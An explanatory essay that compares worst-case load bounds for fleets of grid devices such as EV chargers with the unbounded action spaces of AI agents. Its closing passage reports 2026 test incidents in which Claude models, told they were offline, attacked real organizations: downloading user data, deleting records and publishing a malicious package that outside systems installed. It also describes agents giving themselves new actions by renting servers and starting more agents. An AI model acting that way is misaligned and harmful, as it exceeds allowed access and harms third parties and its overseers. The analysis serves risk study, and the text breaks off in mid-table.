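# Worst-case analysis for device fleets and for open-ended AI agents

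## What makes a fleet's worst case computable?

Worst-case analysis calculates the largest harm a system could do, however unlikely that harm is. Grid planners apply it to fleets of household devices such as car chargers and heat pumps. Companies that hand purchases, code and correspondence to AI agents have reason to want the same calculation for those agents. A fleet here is a large number of devices or software agents that run the same or similar control logic. This similarity is worrying because whatever makes one member act may make all the others act in the same minute.

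A device's rated power is the most it is built to draw or supply. A million home chargers, each rated at 7 kilowatts (kW), can therefore add at most 7 million kW, or 7 gigawatts, of load, even if they all switch on at once. A planner can calculate this limit with one multiplication, without knowing anything about the owners, their cars or the software in the chargers.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a company with fifty purchasing agents. Each agent manages one product line and may place supplier orders of up to $50,000. The company tolerates $250,000 of unhedged exposure over a trading day, and on ordinary days the agents stay well below that. Then a supplier's price alert makes "buy now" the sensible choice for all fifty. If each places one order at the cap, the total is $2.5 million. This worst case too takes a single multiplication, but only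 because somebody wrote a $50,000 cap into the agents' spending instructions. Without the cap, nothing in the agent itself would provide a figure to multiply by fifty.

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools and takes actions with limited human review. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, describes such a system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software, which gives the model tools for a range of discretionary actions. A tool call is one request by the agent to outside software, such as to place an order, run code or send a message. A permission is a right to use a tool, account or file, and it comes from outside the agent. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes such permissions for the company's model, Claude. Users can allow or block "connectors" to other services and grant access once or permanently, and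 a firm's administrators choose which connectors the staff may use. The action space of a device or agent is the set of things it can do.

### The sum of the maxima

Number the members of a fleet from 1 to *n*. Member *i* has an action space Aᵢ, and putting it at the setting aᵢ has an effect eᵢ(aᵢ), in kilowatts or in dollars. If each member's effect depends only on its own setting, and the effects add, then

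max [e₁(a₁) + e₂(a₂) + … + eₙ(aₙ)] = max e₁(a₁) + max e₂(a₂) + … + max eₙ(aₙ)

The maximum on the left runs over every combination of settings in the fleet, and each maximum on the right runs over the settings of one member. The equation means that the largest total equals the sum of the individual maxima.

No combination of settings can exceed the right-hand side, because no term in the total can exceed its own maximum. The combination with every member at its own worst setting reaches it, and that combination is possible because one member's setting never rules out a setting for another. Optimization theorists call such problems separable. In *Decomposition Methods*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Boyd describes the case of minimizing a sum of two functions. If each variable has its own function and its own constraints, one can solve for each variable alone. Maximizing is the same problem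 with the signs reversed.

Computing the worst case for a million chargers doesn't require searching all their joint states. If each charger can only be on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 such states, a number with 301,030 digits.

An example with three devices shows how to add up the power. Negative numbers mean that a device supplies power to the grid, as a two-way charger does when it discharges a car's battery.

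| Device | Lowest setting (kW) | Highest setting (kW) | Largest upward swing (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way charger | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Heat pump | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Two-way charger | −7 | 7 | 14 |
| All three | −7 | 17 | 24 |

The two-way charger can go from supplying 7 kW to drawing 7 kW, a change of 14 kW. A planner who cares about sudden changes has to use that change as the effect in the identity. Adding up the rated draws gives 17 kW and misses 7 kW of the swing. The same applies to the two-way cars modelled in *Aggregation and Disaggregation of Energetic Flexibility from Distributed Energy Resources* (Müller, Szabó and colleagues, 2017), which have limits of −3 and +3 kW and can each swing by 6 kW.

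Much of this ease comes from asking a modest question. Aggregators, the firms that pool household devices and sell their flexibility, ask a broader one because they want to know every power profile a fleet could follow over a day. *Exact Characterization of Aggregate Flexibility via Generalized Polymatroids* (Mukhi, Loho and Abate, 2025) explains that this set is the Minkowski sum of the devices' sets, meaning all the totals that come from picking one feasible profile for each device. If the devices have only power limits, the sets are boxes and adding them is trivial. Batteries also have energy limits, which tie one hour to the next, and computing the Minkowski sum of general shapes of this kind is NP-hard (no known method is fast in all cases). The exact set can have as many as T! corners for T time steps, or about 6 × 10²³ for a day of 24 hourly steps.

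The worst case at one moment depends only on the furthest point of the set in one direction, so those corners aren't needed. *Computationally Transparent Power Flexibility Aggregation via Directional Support Evaluation* (Zhai, Du and Chen, 2026) computes this quantity, the support function, which is the largest value of a weighted total over the feasible set. The support function of a Minkowski sum is the sum of the members' support functions, which generalizes the identity above. Leaving out the energy limits is safe because the sum of rated powers is still a true upper limit, though it may be higher than anything the batteries could sustain.

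### Four conditions

Going back over the proof, one can read off what the planner had to know:

1. the set of settings each member has, and that this set stays fixed;
2. the largest effect each member can have over that set;
3. that the effects share a unit and add;
4. how many members there are.

Knowing a device's possible settings and knowing its largest effect are separate requirements, though planners seldom think of them that way because a rated power covers both. A maximum holds only for the set of settings over which it was computed. If a retrofit lets a one-way charger discharge as well, its swing rises from 7 to 14 kW, and every total that includes the old figure is too low.

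Additivity can fail in two ways, and only one of them is dangerous. The harmless failure occurs when devices share a limit, such as the capacity of the cable or transformer that feeds them. Zhai and colleagues point out that the fleet's feasible set is then no longer the plain Minkowski sum. In their small test case of 20 devices, eight batteries can each charge from the grid at 5 kW or more, so their maxima alone sum to at least 40 kW, but the whole portfolio shares a grid limit of 25 kW. The portfolio can't reach the sum of maxima, but that sum is still an upper limit because a shared limit only removes combinations.

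Adding up the members' individual worst cases can badly understate the fleet's worst case when members interact. Suppose two purchasing agents can each commit at most $50,000, but their two orders together breach a condition of the company's bank loan, at a cost of $1 million. The individual maxima add up to $100,000, while the pair's worst case is $1.1 million, eleven times as much. Boyd's slides cover the related case of a "complicating" variable, which appears in several members' terms at once, so the problem splits into separate parts only after somebody fixes that variable. A planner can still get a valid upper limit if each member's maximum already covers the worst that the others might do, which in practice requires knowing the interactions in advance.

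On the grid, everything is measured in kilowatts, so the quantities can be added directly. For agents, Mohammadi allows the charge for an action to be a vector when money, data loss, availability and legal exposure have no common measure. One can then add up each component separately and report four maxima, or choose weights, such as a dollar amount per deleted record, and report one. The arithmetic works either way, but the single total is only as sound as the weights, which are a matter of judgment.

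A fleet's worst case is a sum over its members, so it can't be computed unless the number of members is known. A utility can count the chargers, but counting agents takes more thought because, as NIST notes, an agent system may contain several sub-agents.

### Perfect synchronization comes included

The size of a fleet's worst case does not depend on what synchronizes the devices, whether that is a cheap-rate tariff that starts at midnight, a faulty update, or an intruder in the manufacturer's servers. The right-hand side of the identity already puts every member at its worst setting at the same moment, so it covers these causes and any that nobody has thought of. This is probably the method's most valuable property, since lists of causes are always incomplete.

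The worst-case figure, the sum of the individual maxima, is usually much higher than the demand a fleet actually reaches. Engineers measure this gap with the coincidence factor. Electropedia's *coincidence factor* (1973), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, defines it as the simultaneous maximum demand of a group within a period, divided by the sum of the members' individual maximum demands in that period. It cannot exceed 1, because a group's total demand can never exceed the sum of its members' maxima, and it is normally far lower. *Effect of electric vehicles, heat pumps, and solar panels on low-voltage feeders* (2024), which uses 42,089 Flemish smart-meter profiles, finds values of about 0.4 for groups of ten homes with electric cars and about 0.2 for large groups. A planner who sizes a cable by a factor of 0.2 is assuming that households will keep behaving independently,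 which the worst-case figure does not assume.

### A short list of actions is not a bound

Whether a worst case is computable depends on whether the possible actions have a maximum, not on whether there are few enough to write down. A charger that can run at any power between 0 and 7 kW has infinitely many settings, but its maximum is 7 kW. By contrast, an agent whose only available action is "transfer any amount" has no maximum implied by its menu.

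A fleet's worst case is computable if the effect of its actions has a known ceiling over the whole action space. The length of the list of actions matters little. A finite list does guarantee a maximum if every entry has one definite effect, as "transfer $100 to the landlord, once" does. But most tool calls take inputs, such as an amount, a recipient or a piece of code, and each input turns a single entry into many possible actions.

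A permission that allows or blocks a tool is not comparable to a device's rated power, because it determines which kinds of action are possible but may not limit their size. Mohammadi proposes that each tool's specification declare an exposure bound along with the type of effect, which is much closer to the power rating printed on a charger. The agent's environment can also set a limit. An agent allowed to transfer any amount from an account that holds $3,000 and has no overdraft can lose at most $3,000. But if the account holds the company's entire cash reserve, the limit is a vacuous bound, meaning that it is true but too large to guide any decision.

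### Maximum losses and unlikely losses

None of the limits so far involves a probability. Banks mostly use a different kind of limit, one that losses stay below in all but a small fraction of cases. Mohammadi's simulation gives both kinds for the same purchase. The company can lose at most $50,000 on a $50,000 order, but it usually recovers most of the value, and in 95 per cent of cases it loses less than $26,000.

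The $26,000 is a value-at-risk, the loss that is exceeded only with a stated small probability, here 5 per cent. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, explain value-at-risk as the smallest loss in a stated worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 5 per cent of days, and expected shortfall as the average loss in those cases. An analyst can estimate both from records by sorting the losses and keeping the worst 5 per cent. The table does this for two invented fleets over 100 days, in thousands of dollars.

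| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst day | 60 | 900 |
| Second worst | 55 | 400 |
| Third worst | 50 | 100 |
| Fourth worst | 45 | 60 |
| Fifth worst | 40 | 40 |
| **Value-at-risk (5%)** | 40 | 40 |
| **Expected shortfall (5%)** | 50 | 300 |

The two fleets have the same value-at-risk, but they are not equally risky. Acerbi and Tasche object to value-at-risk for this reason, since it doesn't measure how bad the losses beyond the threshold are. Expected shortfall does, so it differs between the two fleets. Neither figure is a maximum, and day 101 could be worse than anything in the table.

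A fleet's value-at-risk also can't be calculated by adding up the values for its individual agents. Suppose that each of the fifty purchasing agents has a 4 per cent chance of losing $50,000 on a given day. Since 4 is less than 5, each agent's value-at-risk at the 5 per cent level is zero, and so is the sum. Yet if the agents go wrong independently, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one of them loses money that day, and the fleet's value-at-risk is $200,000. If a shared trigger makes them all go wrong on the same days, the fleet loses $2.5 million on 4 days in 100, but its value-at-risk is zero.

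Expected shortfall works much better here. It is $40,000 for each agent, because the agent loses money on four-fifths of its worst 5 per cent of days and nothing on the rest. For fifty agents, that adds up to $2 million. The fleet's expected shortfall equals this sum when the agents share a trigger and is lower when they are independent. Acerbi and Tasche show that the expected shortfall of the whole never exceeds the sum for the parts, so the sum is a safe upper bound even if all the agents lose money on the same days, as it is with maxima. But calculating the $2.5 million maximum required only the cap on each order, whereas the $2 million also required the 4 per cent chance of a loss, which someone has to estimate from a record of past losses or from a model.

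Bank regulators use both kinds of limit. The Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology* defines value-at-risk and expected shortfall for the international rules on bank capital, and its *Internal models approach* requires banks to calculate expected shortfall at the 97.5 per cent level, which is the average over the worst 2.5 per cent of outcomes. If a risk has too few real market prices for a bank to model it this way, the bank must propose a stress scenario, and if it has none that its supervisor will accept, it must use the maximum possible loss. This works only if the loss has a maximum. A bank that buys a bond can lose at most the price it paid, but a bank that promises to sell shares it doesn't own at a fixed price has no maximum loss, because the share price can always go higher.

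## How do grid planners bound a synchronized swing, and when does the bound fail?

The million home chargers in the earlier example, each rated at 7 kW, can draw at most 7 GW. If only one in eight is running at the busiest moment (a coincidence factor of 0.125), they draw 0.875 GW. This lower figure holds only while households keep charging at different times.

A planner also needs to know how fast the load arrives, because generators have to match demand from second to second. Any mismatch changes the frequency of the alternating current, which is 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe. The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises in the opposite case. Spreading the starts over several minutes gives generators time to adjust their output.

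| Starts spread evenly over | Average rise per second | Average rise per minute | Final load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 seconds | 11.7 MW | 700 MW | 7 GW |
| 1,800 seconds | 3.9 MW | 233 MW | 7 GW |

Sygensys' *Resilient Electrical Vehicle Charging* (2022), a British start-up's report for the company that then ran Great Britain's grid, gives some idea of how steep these ramps are. Weekday morning demand can climb at 10 GW an hour, or about 167 MW per minute, and the control room expects this. When three interconnectors (cables to other countries) simultaneously changed their flows by a total of about 2,050 MW, at up to 275 MW per minute, the frequency moved just outside its operational limits. A million chargers starting over ten minutes would produce a ramp two and a half times as steep as the interconnectors did, with a total change more than three times as large.

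### Britain's random-delay rule

Great Britain requires this kind of spread. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require a charge point to wait for a random time, to the nearest second, whenever it would start charging or change its rate. The default maximum wait is 600 seconds, but charge points must support waits of up to 1,800 seconds and let a company adjust the maximum remotely.

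The owner can cancel the delay each time. The delay also doesn't apply if something else has already imposed an equivalent one, or while the charger is providing "response" services, which means changing its demand to help the grid. This last exemption makes sense because help that arrives ten minutes late may be useless, but it removes the delay from chargers that are acting on a common signal.

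If the waits are independent, about 1,667 of a million chargers start in any given second, with a standard deviation of 41, so the load climbs steadily. But if a programming error gave every charger the same wait, all 7 GW would arrive in one step, up to ten minutes late. A software error can therefore break the limit on the ramp, but not the 7 GW limit, which depends only on the hardware.

The delay can't lower the final load, because it only postpones when chargers start. After ten minutes, all the chargers are running except any whose cars are already full. A longer delay makes the ramp gentler, but the necessary delay grows with the fleet. To keep the ramp below the 275 MW per minute of the interconnector episode, a 7 GW fleet needs a delay of about 25 minutes. A 10 GW fleet needs 36 minutes, which is more than the half-hour that chargers must support. Sygensys considers a case in which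 half the vehicles waiting to charge switch on at the same tariff change. This produces a 10 GW swing, which ramps at 1 GW per minute with the default delay.

Sygensys also lists several gaps in the rule. Some cars start charging on their own timetable, which the charge point's delay doesn't cover. A charge point also can't prevent a car from suddenly drawing less. The government chose ten minutes partly by estimating what drivers would accept, not purely by analyzing what the grid needs. The regulations also create some new synchronization, because they fix the weekday peak hours at 8 to 11 am and 4 to 10 pm, so demand is likely to jump at 11 am and 10 pm.

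The network companies don't expect the delay to be enough for long. Their trade body, the Energy Networks Association, says in a short problem statement, *Is randomised delay from smart chargers a long-term solution?*, that higher charging demand will require another solution. It also worries that many customers could override their chargers at the same time. It mentions Australia's "dynamic operating envelope", which offers cars whatever capacity the network has available at the time. Unlike a random delay, such an envelope limits the level of the load, but only if the chargers receive the limit and keep to it.

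### The largest loss the grid is prepared for

Sygensys was working on Project REV (Resilient Electric Vehicle Charging), a study of what mass charging could do to the British grid within seconds. The project's second report, National Grid ESO's *Resilient Electric Vehicle Charging* (2022), applies the multiplication to the whole country. If all electric vehicles charged at once at 7 kW in the late 2030s, they would draw over 200 GW, roughly three times the 68.9 GW grid capacity that the report gives for comparison. Without managed charging, they are forecast to draw up to 25 GW at the weekday evening peak, with about one vehicle in eight charging, which is the source of the 0.125 in the example above.

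National Grid ESO doesn't expect the load ever to reach 200 GW, because drivers charge at different times and many don't need to charge every day. But if even 1 per cent of the vehicles started charging at the same instant, the load would jump by more than 2 GW, which is enough to cause trouble.

Newer official forecasts still point to very large fleets. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which has replaced National Grid ESO, expects electric vehicles to be the largest single source of flexibility in its outlook to 2050. NESO's *Bold and sustained action on clean energy "imperative" now and beyond 2030* puts their contribution at 51 GW at peak, more than the capacity of today's gas-fired power stations. That figure measures the help NESO hopes to get, not a worst case, but a fleet able to shift demand by that much could also add a lot of demand at the wrong time.

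UK Power Networks' *2026 DFES Report* (2026) covers only the company's area in London and the south-east and east of England. One of its scenarios has 360,000 battery cars and vans there in 2025, about 5 million in 2035 and 9.3 million in 2050. If each had a 7 kW charger, the chargers' combined rated power would be 2.5 GW, 35 GW and 65 GW.

Grid planners don't prepare for swings of this size. They work from a list of "secured events", described by Ofgem (2026), the energy regulator. If any event on the list would push the frequency or another quantity past its limit, the operator must change how it runs the system until none would. The operator's precautions include reserves to cover the loss of the largest single source of supply. Watt-Logic's *NESO cutting exports during a low frequency event* (2026), a post on an energy blog, calls an error of 5.7 GW more than four times this requirement,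 which implies a requirement of at most about 1.4 GW.

A 7 GW step is five times as large as a 1.4 GW one. It would take only 200,000 chargers drawing 7 kW each to reach 1.4 GW, or 100,000 two-way chargers that switched from supplying 7 kW to drawing it. In 2035, 4 per cent of the vehicles in UK Power Networks' area alone would be enough.

The list of secured events also deliberately leaves out some combinations. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) refers to an existing policy of not taking additional actions to secure all simultaneous events. This is reasonable, since reserves cost money, but it isn't worst-case analysis, and it leaves the operator relying on estimates of how likely the combinations are. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025*, an independent expert review of NESO's report, judged the general approach sound but found that it lacked detailed validation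 and used a simplified model of frequency.

National Grid ESO recommended that the industry consider extending the official security standard to "digital contingencies", such as the failure of an internet provider or of an aggregator's computers. It warned that such a failure could have a larger impact than losing a power station or a line. A planner can find this risk by adding up the chargers' ratings, but would miss it by considering only the largest power station.

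### Limits over a whole day

The 7 GW figure describes one moment and doesn't show how long the fleet could keep drawing that much before its batteries fill up. To work that out, a planner needs the fleet's aggregate flexibility set, the Minkowski sum that is generally NP-hard to compute in full.

Mukhi and colleagues found an exact method for an important class of devices. For every set of hours, it calculates the most and least energy that each device could draw during those hours. A profile is feasible if its energy lies between these limits for every set. The table gives the upper limits for two cars that stay plugged in for four hours with 7 kW chargers. One has room for 21 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in its battery, and the other has room for 7 kWh.

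| Hours selected | Car with room for 21 kWh | Car with room for 7 kWh | Half a million of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 7 kWh | 7 kWh | 7 GWh |
| Any two | 14 kWh | 7 kWh | 10.5 GWh |
| Any three | 21 kWh | 7 kWh | 14 GWh |
| All four | 21 kWh | 7 kWh | 14 GWh |

This fleet of a million cars can draw 7 GW in any one of the four hours, but not in more than one. Each limit in the last column is the sum of the individual cars' limits, so the fleet calculation again takes only addition.

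Adding the limits works because of the shape of the devices' flexibility sets. In the table, including another hour never adds more energy to a long selection than it would have added to a shorter one. Mathematicians call this property submodularity. For two selections A and B, and an upper limit b, it means that

b(A) + b(B) ≥ b(A and B together) + b(the hours that A and B share)

If the lower limits have the mirror-image property and the two sets of limits fit together in a certain way, the feasible profiles form a shape called a generalized polymatroid. By an established theorem, the Minkowski sum of such shapes is also a generalized polymatroid, and its limits are the sums of the original limits. Mukhi and colleagues proved that the flexibility set of a battery or a car charger has this shape, even if the device's power and energy limits vary over time.

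A day of 24 hourly steps still has about 33.5 million limits, but a planner who wants the most extreme profile by some linear measure, such as cost, doesn't have to list them. A greedy procedure ranks the hours by that measure and takes as much as the limits allow from each in turn. For 24 steps, this requires 25 evaluations.

Mukhi and colleagues' method assumes that storage doesn't leak and that devices which can also discharge lose no energy when charging or discharging. A house that stores heat from a heat pump breaks the first assumption because the heat escapes. The method also leaves out network constraints and uncertainty about the devices. *Preference-Oriented Aggregation of Heterogeneous Distributed Energy Resources for Reserve Dispatch* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) still treats the exact sum as intractable for mixed fleets of batteries, air conditioners and cars. It uses an inner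 approximation, a smaller set that contains only profiles the fleet can follow.

An inner approximation contains only profiles that the devices can deliver, so it suits a company that sells flexibility. It is unsafe for worst-case analysis because the profiles it omits may include the most harmful one. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier technique that represents two devices only through the hours when both are available. If one is available from 1:00 to 7:00 and the other from 8:00 to 14:00, the approximate set is empty, even though either device could draw its full power. A planner looking for the worst case needs an outer approximation, which contains every feasible profile and perhaps some impossible ones. The simplest is the sum of the devices' rated powers.

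### When households stop acting independently

Planners rarely size cables and transformers for the sum of rated powers, because most of that capacity would go unused. Instead, they multiply that sum by a coincidence factor, which depends on people's behaviour. In *Coincidence Factors for Domestic EV Charging from Driving and Plug-in Behavior*, Bollerslev, Andersen and colleagues (2022) combined a Danish travel survey with data on when drivers of more than 10,000 Nissan Leafs plugged in. The factor was below 25 per cent for groups of more than 50 cars with 11 kW chargers.

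The factor also depends on the charger's power rating. In an earlier study that Bollerslev and colleagues cite, it fell from 45 to 25 per cent when the rating rose from 3.7 to 11 kW, because faster chargers finish sooner and fewer of them overlap. The combined peak rose by only about two-thirds, although the sum of the ratings tripled.

In a small group of devices, the highest load depends largely on chance. As the group grows, the random variation averages out, and Bollerslev and colleagues note that the highest load then comes mainly from coordinating factors such as the evening peak or the pursuit of low prices. Adding more devices therefore doesn't protect against these shared factors.

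Running more simulations doesn't necessarily help either. Storch, Niederle and colleagues modelled three typical city grids with the cars and heat pumps expected in 2050 in *Comparison of Simplified and Detailed Calculation Methods for Forecasting Load Development* (2026). They call coincidence factors conservative because the factors gave higher loads than their detailed simulations. The highest loads in those simulations barely changed between 50 and 100 runs. But each run samples every charger's behaviour separately, so a thousand more would be very unlikely to include an evening when one signal starts every charger. One of the three grids has 85 home chargers of 11 kW, which could draw 935 kW together.

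A cheap night tariff is a signal of this kind. For *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs* (2025), Samende, Akshaya and colleagues recruited 96 British households with electric cars. A company scheduled each car's charging for the cheap hours, typically from 23:30 to 05:30, without checking the load on the local network. The researchers then used the recorded charging to simulate two networks, of 120 and 205 homes, and varied the share of homes with electric cars from 10 to 80 per cent.

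At low shares, the charging spread over the night. From about 20 per cent, a new peak formed at around one in the morning. At 30 per cent it exceeded the traditional evening peak, and at its highest it reached 2.4 times that peak on one heavily loaded network and four times on the others. The cars' location on the network made almost no difference, which fits the explanation that timing was the problem. The charging data are real but the networks are simulated, so the study is stronger evidence for the herding than for the exact height of the peak.

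Samende and colleagues propose that the network operator give each scheduling company a band of capacity that changes with local conditions, and pay it for staying inside the band and spreading out its cars. A company that exceeds its band may lose some of the payment. This would give companies a reason to avoid herding, but it would not physically limit the cars, which could still exceed the band after a software fault.

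Herding invalidates the 0.875 GW estimate but not the 7 GW bound, and several other events could do the same. Sygensys reports that chargers that lose contact with their control system will generally fall back to unmanaged charging and try to fill the battery. They may lose contact because of a failed software update or an outage at an internet provider, a cloud company or an aggregator. Drivers probably prefer this fallback, since they want a full battery in the morning, but it can be the worst option for the grid because every waiting car may start charging at about the same time.

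The same failure can also remove supply. Sygensys warns that if two-way chargers were feeding the grid and stopped when their control system failed, the lost supply could exceed the largest loss the grid is prepared for.

A long power cut has a similar effect. Cars that would have charged on different evenings all need charging at once, and National Grid ESO says charging demand could be exceptionally high when power is restored after a multi-day outage. The size of the rebound is hard to predict because equipment recovers in different ways. In one combination of car, charge point and broadband equipment that Sygensys analysed, an interruption of a tenth of a second stopped the charging until somebody reset it by hand, and communications took nearly three minutes to return after an outage. Sygensys cautions that other combinations could behave very differently.

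People can also synchronize their charging without being coordinated. Sygensys describes "panic charging", in which drivers who hear of a storm or a possible shortage press the "charge now" button, which bypasses most of the smart controls. A warning intended to protect the supply could therefore increase demand when spare supply is lowest.

### When the total itself is wrong

The sum of rated powers remains a valid bound in all these events, but only if planners have the correct number of devices and the correct rating for each. In 2022, National Grid ESO found that third parties had little or no obligation to tell network companies the number, location or characteristics of devices, and that there were no real-time data. If one manufacturer's charge points malfunctioned, it would be impossible to diagnose the problem from the grid's side.

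The 7 kW figure is also an assumption. Sygensys notes that manufacturers already make cars with 40 kW two-way onboard chargers, for countries where three-phase home supplies are common. A single-phase British home can't supply that much, because its main fuse limits it to about 23 kW or less. Planners with no device inventory could therefore get a cruder bound by counting homes instead of chargers. A million homes could draw at most 23 GW, which is more than three times the figure for the chargers but also covers every heat pump, oven and unregistered charger behind the fuses.

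Planners must also use a total that matches the swing they want to bound. If all million chargers can discharge as well as charge, the largest swing is 14 GW, so a software update that enables discharging can double the worst case without anyone installing a new device.

### When the grid itself gives the signal

Every device on a grid is exposed to nearly the same frequency, so frequency can synchronize devices without an internet connection. Germany's 50.2 Hz problem shows how dangerous this can be.

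Solar panels feed the grid through inverters, which turn their output into alternating current. German rules once required an inverter to shut down immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This was sensible when there were few panels, since a high frequency means there is too much supply. But the number of panels grew until together they produced several gigawatts on sunny days. The rule could then have turned a mild surplus into a severe shortage. According to an account that Sygensys reproduces, it could have removed more generation at once than all the balancing power available across Europe for the first automatic response.

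Inverters working as the rules required could have caused this without any hacker, tariff or software fault. A planner could easily have calculated the size of the loss by adding up the inverters' outputs. The rule had in effect set the coincidence factor to 1, which became dangerous only as the fleet grew. NESO's project summary, *Resilient Electric Vehicle charging (REV)*, cites the German case as a short-term fix with unintended longer-term consequences.

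Sygensys worries that chargers could repeat the problem in Britain. Planned rules would require storage devices to help when the grid frequency falls. A programmer looking for the simplest permitted design might make all chargers stop charging below 49.5 Hz and all two-way chargers supply full power below 49 Hz. By the 2030s this could produce two sudden steps of more than 10 GW each, which would push the frequency in the right direction but much too hard.

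Protective equipment can also make a disturbance worse by disconnecting devices, as it did in Texas in May 2021. Sygensys recounts that protective equipment cleared a fault at a gas-fired power plant in three cycles of the alternating current, about a twentieth of a second. Solar plants up to 200 miles away still cut their output by more than 1,100 MW in total.

Britain had similar trouble on 9 August 2019. Small generators carry protection that switches them off if they become separated from the main grid, so that they don't electrify wires that people think are dead. Many of these devices detect separation from a rapid change in frequency. National Grid ESO reports that during a large loss of supply that day, 350 MW of small generators disconnected because the frequency was changing faster than an old limit of 0.125 Hz per second. A related form of protection disconnected another 150 MW.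 Both disconnections added to the shortage of supply.

A simple formula shows how a step in load can set off such protection. Just after the step, and before any reserves respond,

rate of change of frequency = 50 × P ÷ (2 × E)

Here P is the size of the step in gigawatts and E is the grid's inertia, the energy stored in its spinning machines, in gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA·s). Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025) says that it had earlier approved a reduction in Britain's minimum inertia from 140 to 120 GVA·s, and that NESO now recommended 102. The newer limit for the protection is 1 Hz per second, lasting half a second. Rearranging the formula gives the smallest step that reaches this rate:

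| Minimum inertia (GVA·s) | Step that reaches 1 Hz per second | Number of 7 kW chargers |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 5.6 GW | 800,000 |
| 120 | 4.8 GW | 686,000 |
| 102 | 4.1 GW | 583,000 |

A million chargers starting at once would exceed the protection limit in every row of the table. At 102 GVA·s, the frequency would begin to fall at about 1.7 Hz per second. Whether a smaller number is safe can depend on the grid. If 700,000 chargers started at once, they would stay below the limit at 140 GVA·s but exceed it at 120 GVA·s.

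The formula simplifies the grid by treating the country as a single spinning machine. National Grid ESO found that frequency can change faster in some regions than in the country as a whole, so generators far from a fault may disconnect first. In one simulation of the British grid, which restored the old protection limit to highlight the effect, the loss of 1,000 MW in south-east England caused disconnections in Scotland.

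A bound on the size of a swing doesn't limit how often the swing repeats. According to Sygensys, a few early users of smart charging found that an aggregator repeatedly switched the car's charger on and a home energy manager switched it off again to protect the house's supply. If a fleet did this in step, its load could alternate between zero and 7 GW without exceeding the bound. The British grid has a natural oscillation between Scotland and England, and load changes that repeated in time with it would tend to reinforce it.

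Correcting the devices' settings is much cheaper before there are millions of them. National Grid ESO reports that by 2022 Britain had paid £29 million to update the protection at 8,845 generator sites, plus £4.1 million to run the programme. It describes updating more than 10 million chargers as daunting, if not impossible.

### Would hijacked appliances black out a grid?

Researchers have argued about what happens if someone synchronizes a fleet on purpose. In *BlackIoT* (2018), Soltan, Mittal and Poor considered an attacker who controls many high-power internet-connected appliances, such as air conditioners and water heaters, and switches them on or off together. The attacker doesn't need to break into the grid's own computers. The researchers' simulations suggested that the sudden change in demand could destabilize the frequency or overload lines, and in some cases the failures could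 spread until much of the grid was down.

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick replied in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019) that this gave too little weight to the grid's protection. When the frequency falls too far, relays automatically disconnect blocks of customers, which reduces demand and can save the rest of the system. In their simulations, which included such defences, these attacks could still cut off some customers or split the grid into parts, but a complete blackout was much harder to cause.

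The two sides agree on the bound, since both could calculate the same maximum change in demand from the number of hijacked appliances and their ratings. They disagree about how the grid would respond, which depends on its reserves, lines and protection settings. The reply seems to merit more weight as an account of existing grids, because real grids have these defences, though the defences may not work as well in future.

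National Grid ESO expects two-way chargers to make the automatic disconnection of customers less effective. If relays cut off a district whose homes are using 100 MW while its parked cars supply 60 MW, the grid sheds only 40 MW of demand. Chargers also lack the natural fall in demand that helps the grid when voltage drops. A traditional electric heater draws about 10 per cent less power when the voltage falls by 5 per cent, but Sygensys found that a typical car charger keeps drawing roughly the same power.

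### Megawatts and damage

Sygensys quotes the regulator's finding that the 2019 power cut left more than a million customers without power and disrupted more than 500 rail services. Some organizations had trouble because of their own safety systems or faulty back-up supplies. Even with a perfect inventory of every device on the grid, nobody could have calculated the number of disrupted rail services from the megawatts lost.

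A million chargers can change the load by at most 7 GW, but a limit on the change in load doesn't limit the damage. The damage also depends on how quickly the load changes, how much inertia and reserve the grid has at the time, which other devices disconnect, and what the people who lose power were using it for.

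## Why does an AI agent have no rated power?

Suppose a company gives an office agent a web browser, an email account, a payment card with a $5,000 limit, and a code interpreter that runs whatever program the agent writes. To calculate this agent's worst case the way a grid planner does for chargers, the company would need a fixed set of actions, the largest effect any of them could have, a unit for adding up effects, and the number of agents. The agent meets none of these four conditions, although the card alone meets all of them.

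### The set of actions can grow

A charger gains a new setting only when someone alters its hardware or software, whereas an agent can give itself new actions while it works. It can write a program that does something none of its tools can do, open an account on a website, ask a colleague for access to a folder, or rent a server with the card and start more agents on it.

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, catalogued 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026, and treats an agent's tools as defining its action space. That space is fairly clearly bounded for a narrow tool, such as one that only transfers a particular cryptocurrency. But a browser lets an agent use every form and button on every website that accepts it. Website owners change these daily, so the agent's possible actions would keep changing even if it never learned anything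 new.

Agents increasingly use such open-ended tools. Stein found that tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of use over the 16 months, mainly because of tools that let an agent operate a whole browser or computer. These figures are based on downloads, so they don't show whether an agent ever called the tool. AI also helps build these tools. The share of new tool servers that showed signs of AI assistance rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026.

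Unused permissions also belong in the set. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats them like a bank's undrawn credit lines and proposes a conversion factor for the share of dormant access that an attack would turn into real exposure. A worst-case calculation would have to set that factor to 1.

### Intended and actual action spaces

Several tests of hacking ability in 2026 went wrong in a way that bears on this condition. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's computer. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of real organizations.

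| Model | What it did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository | 15 outside systems installed it, and the model reached a security company's database |
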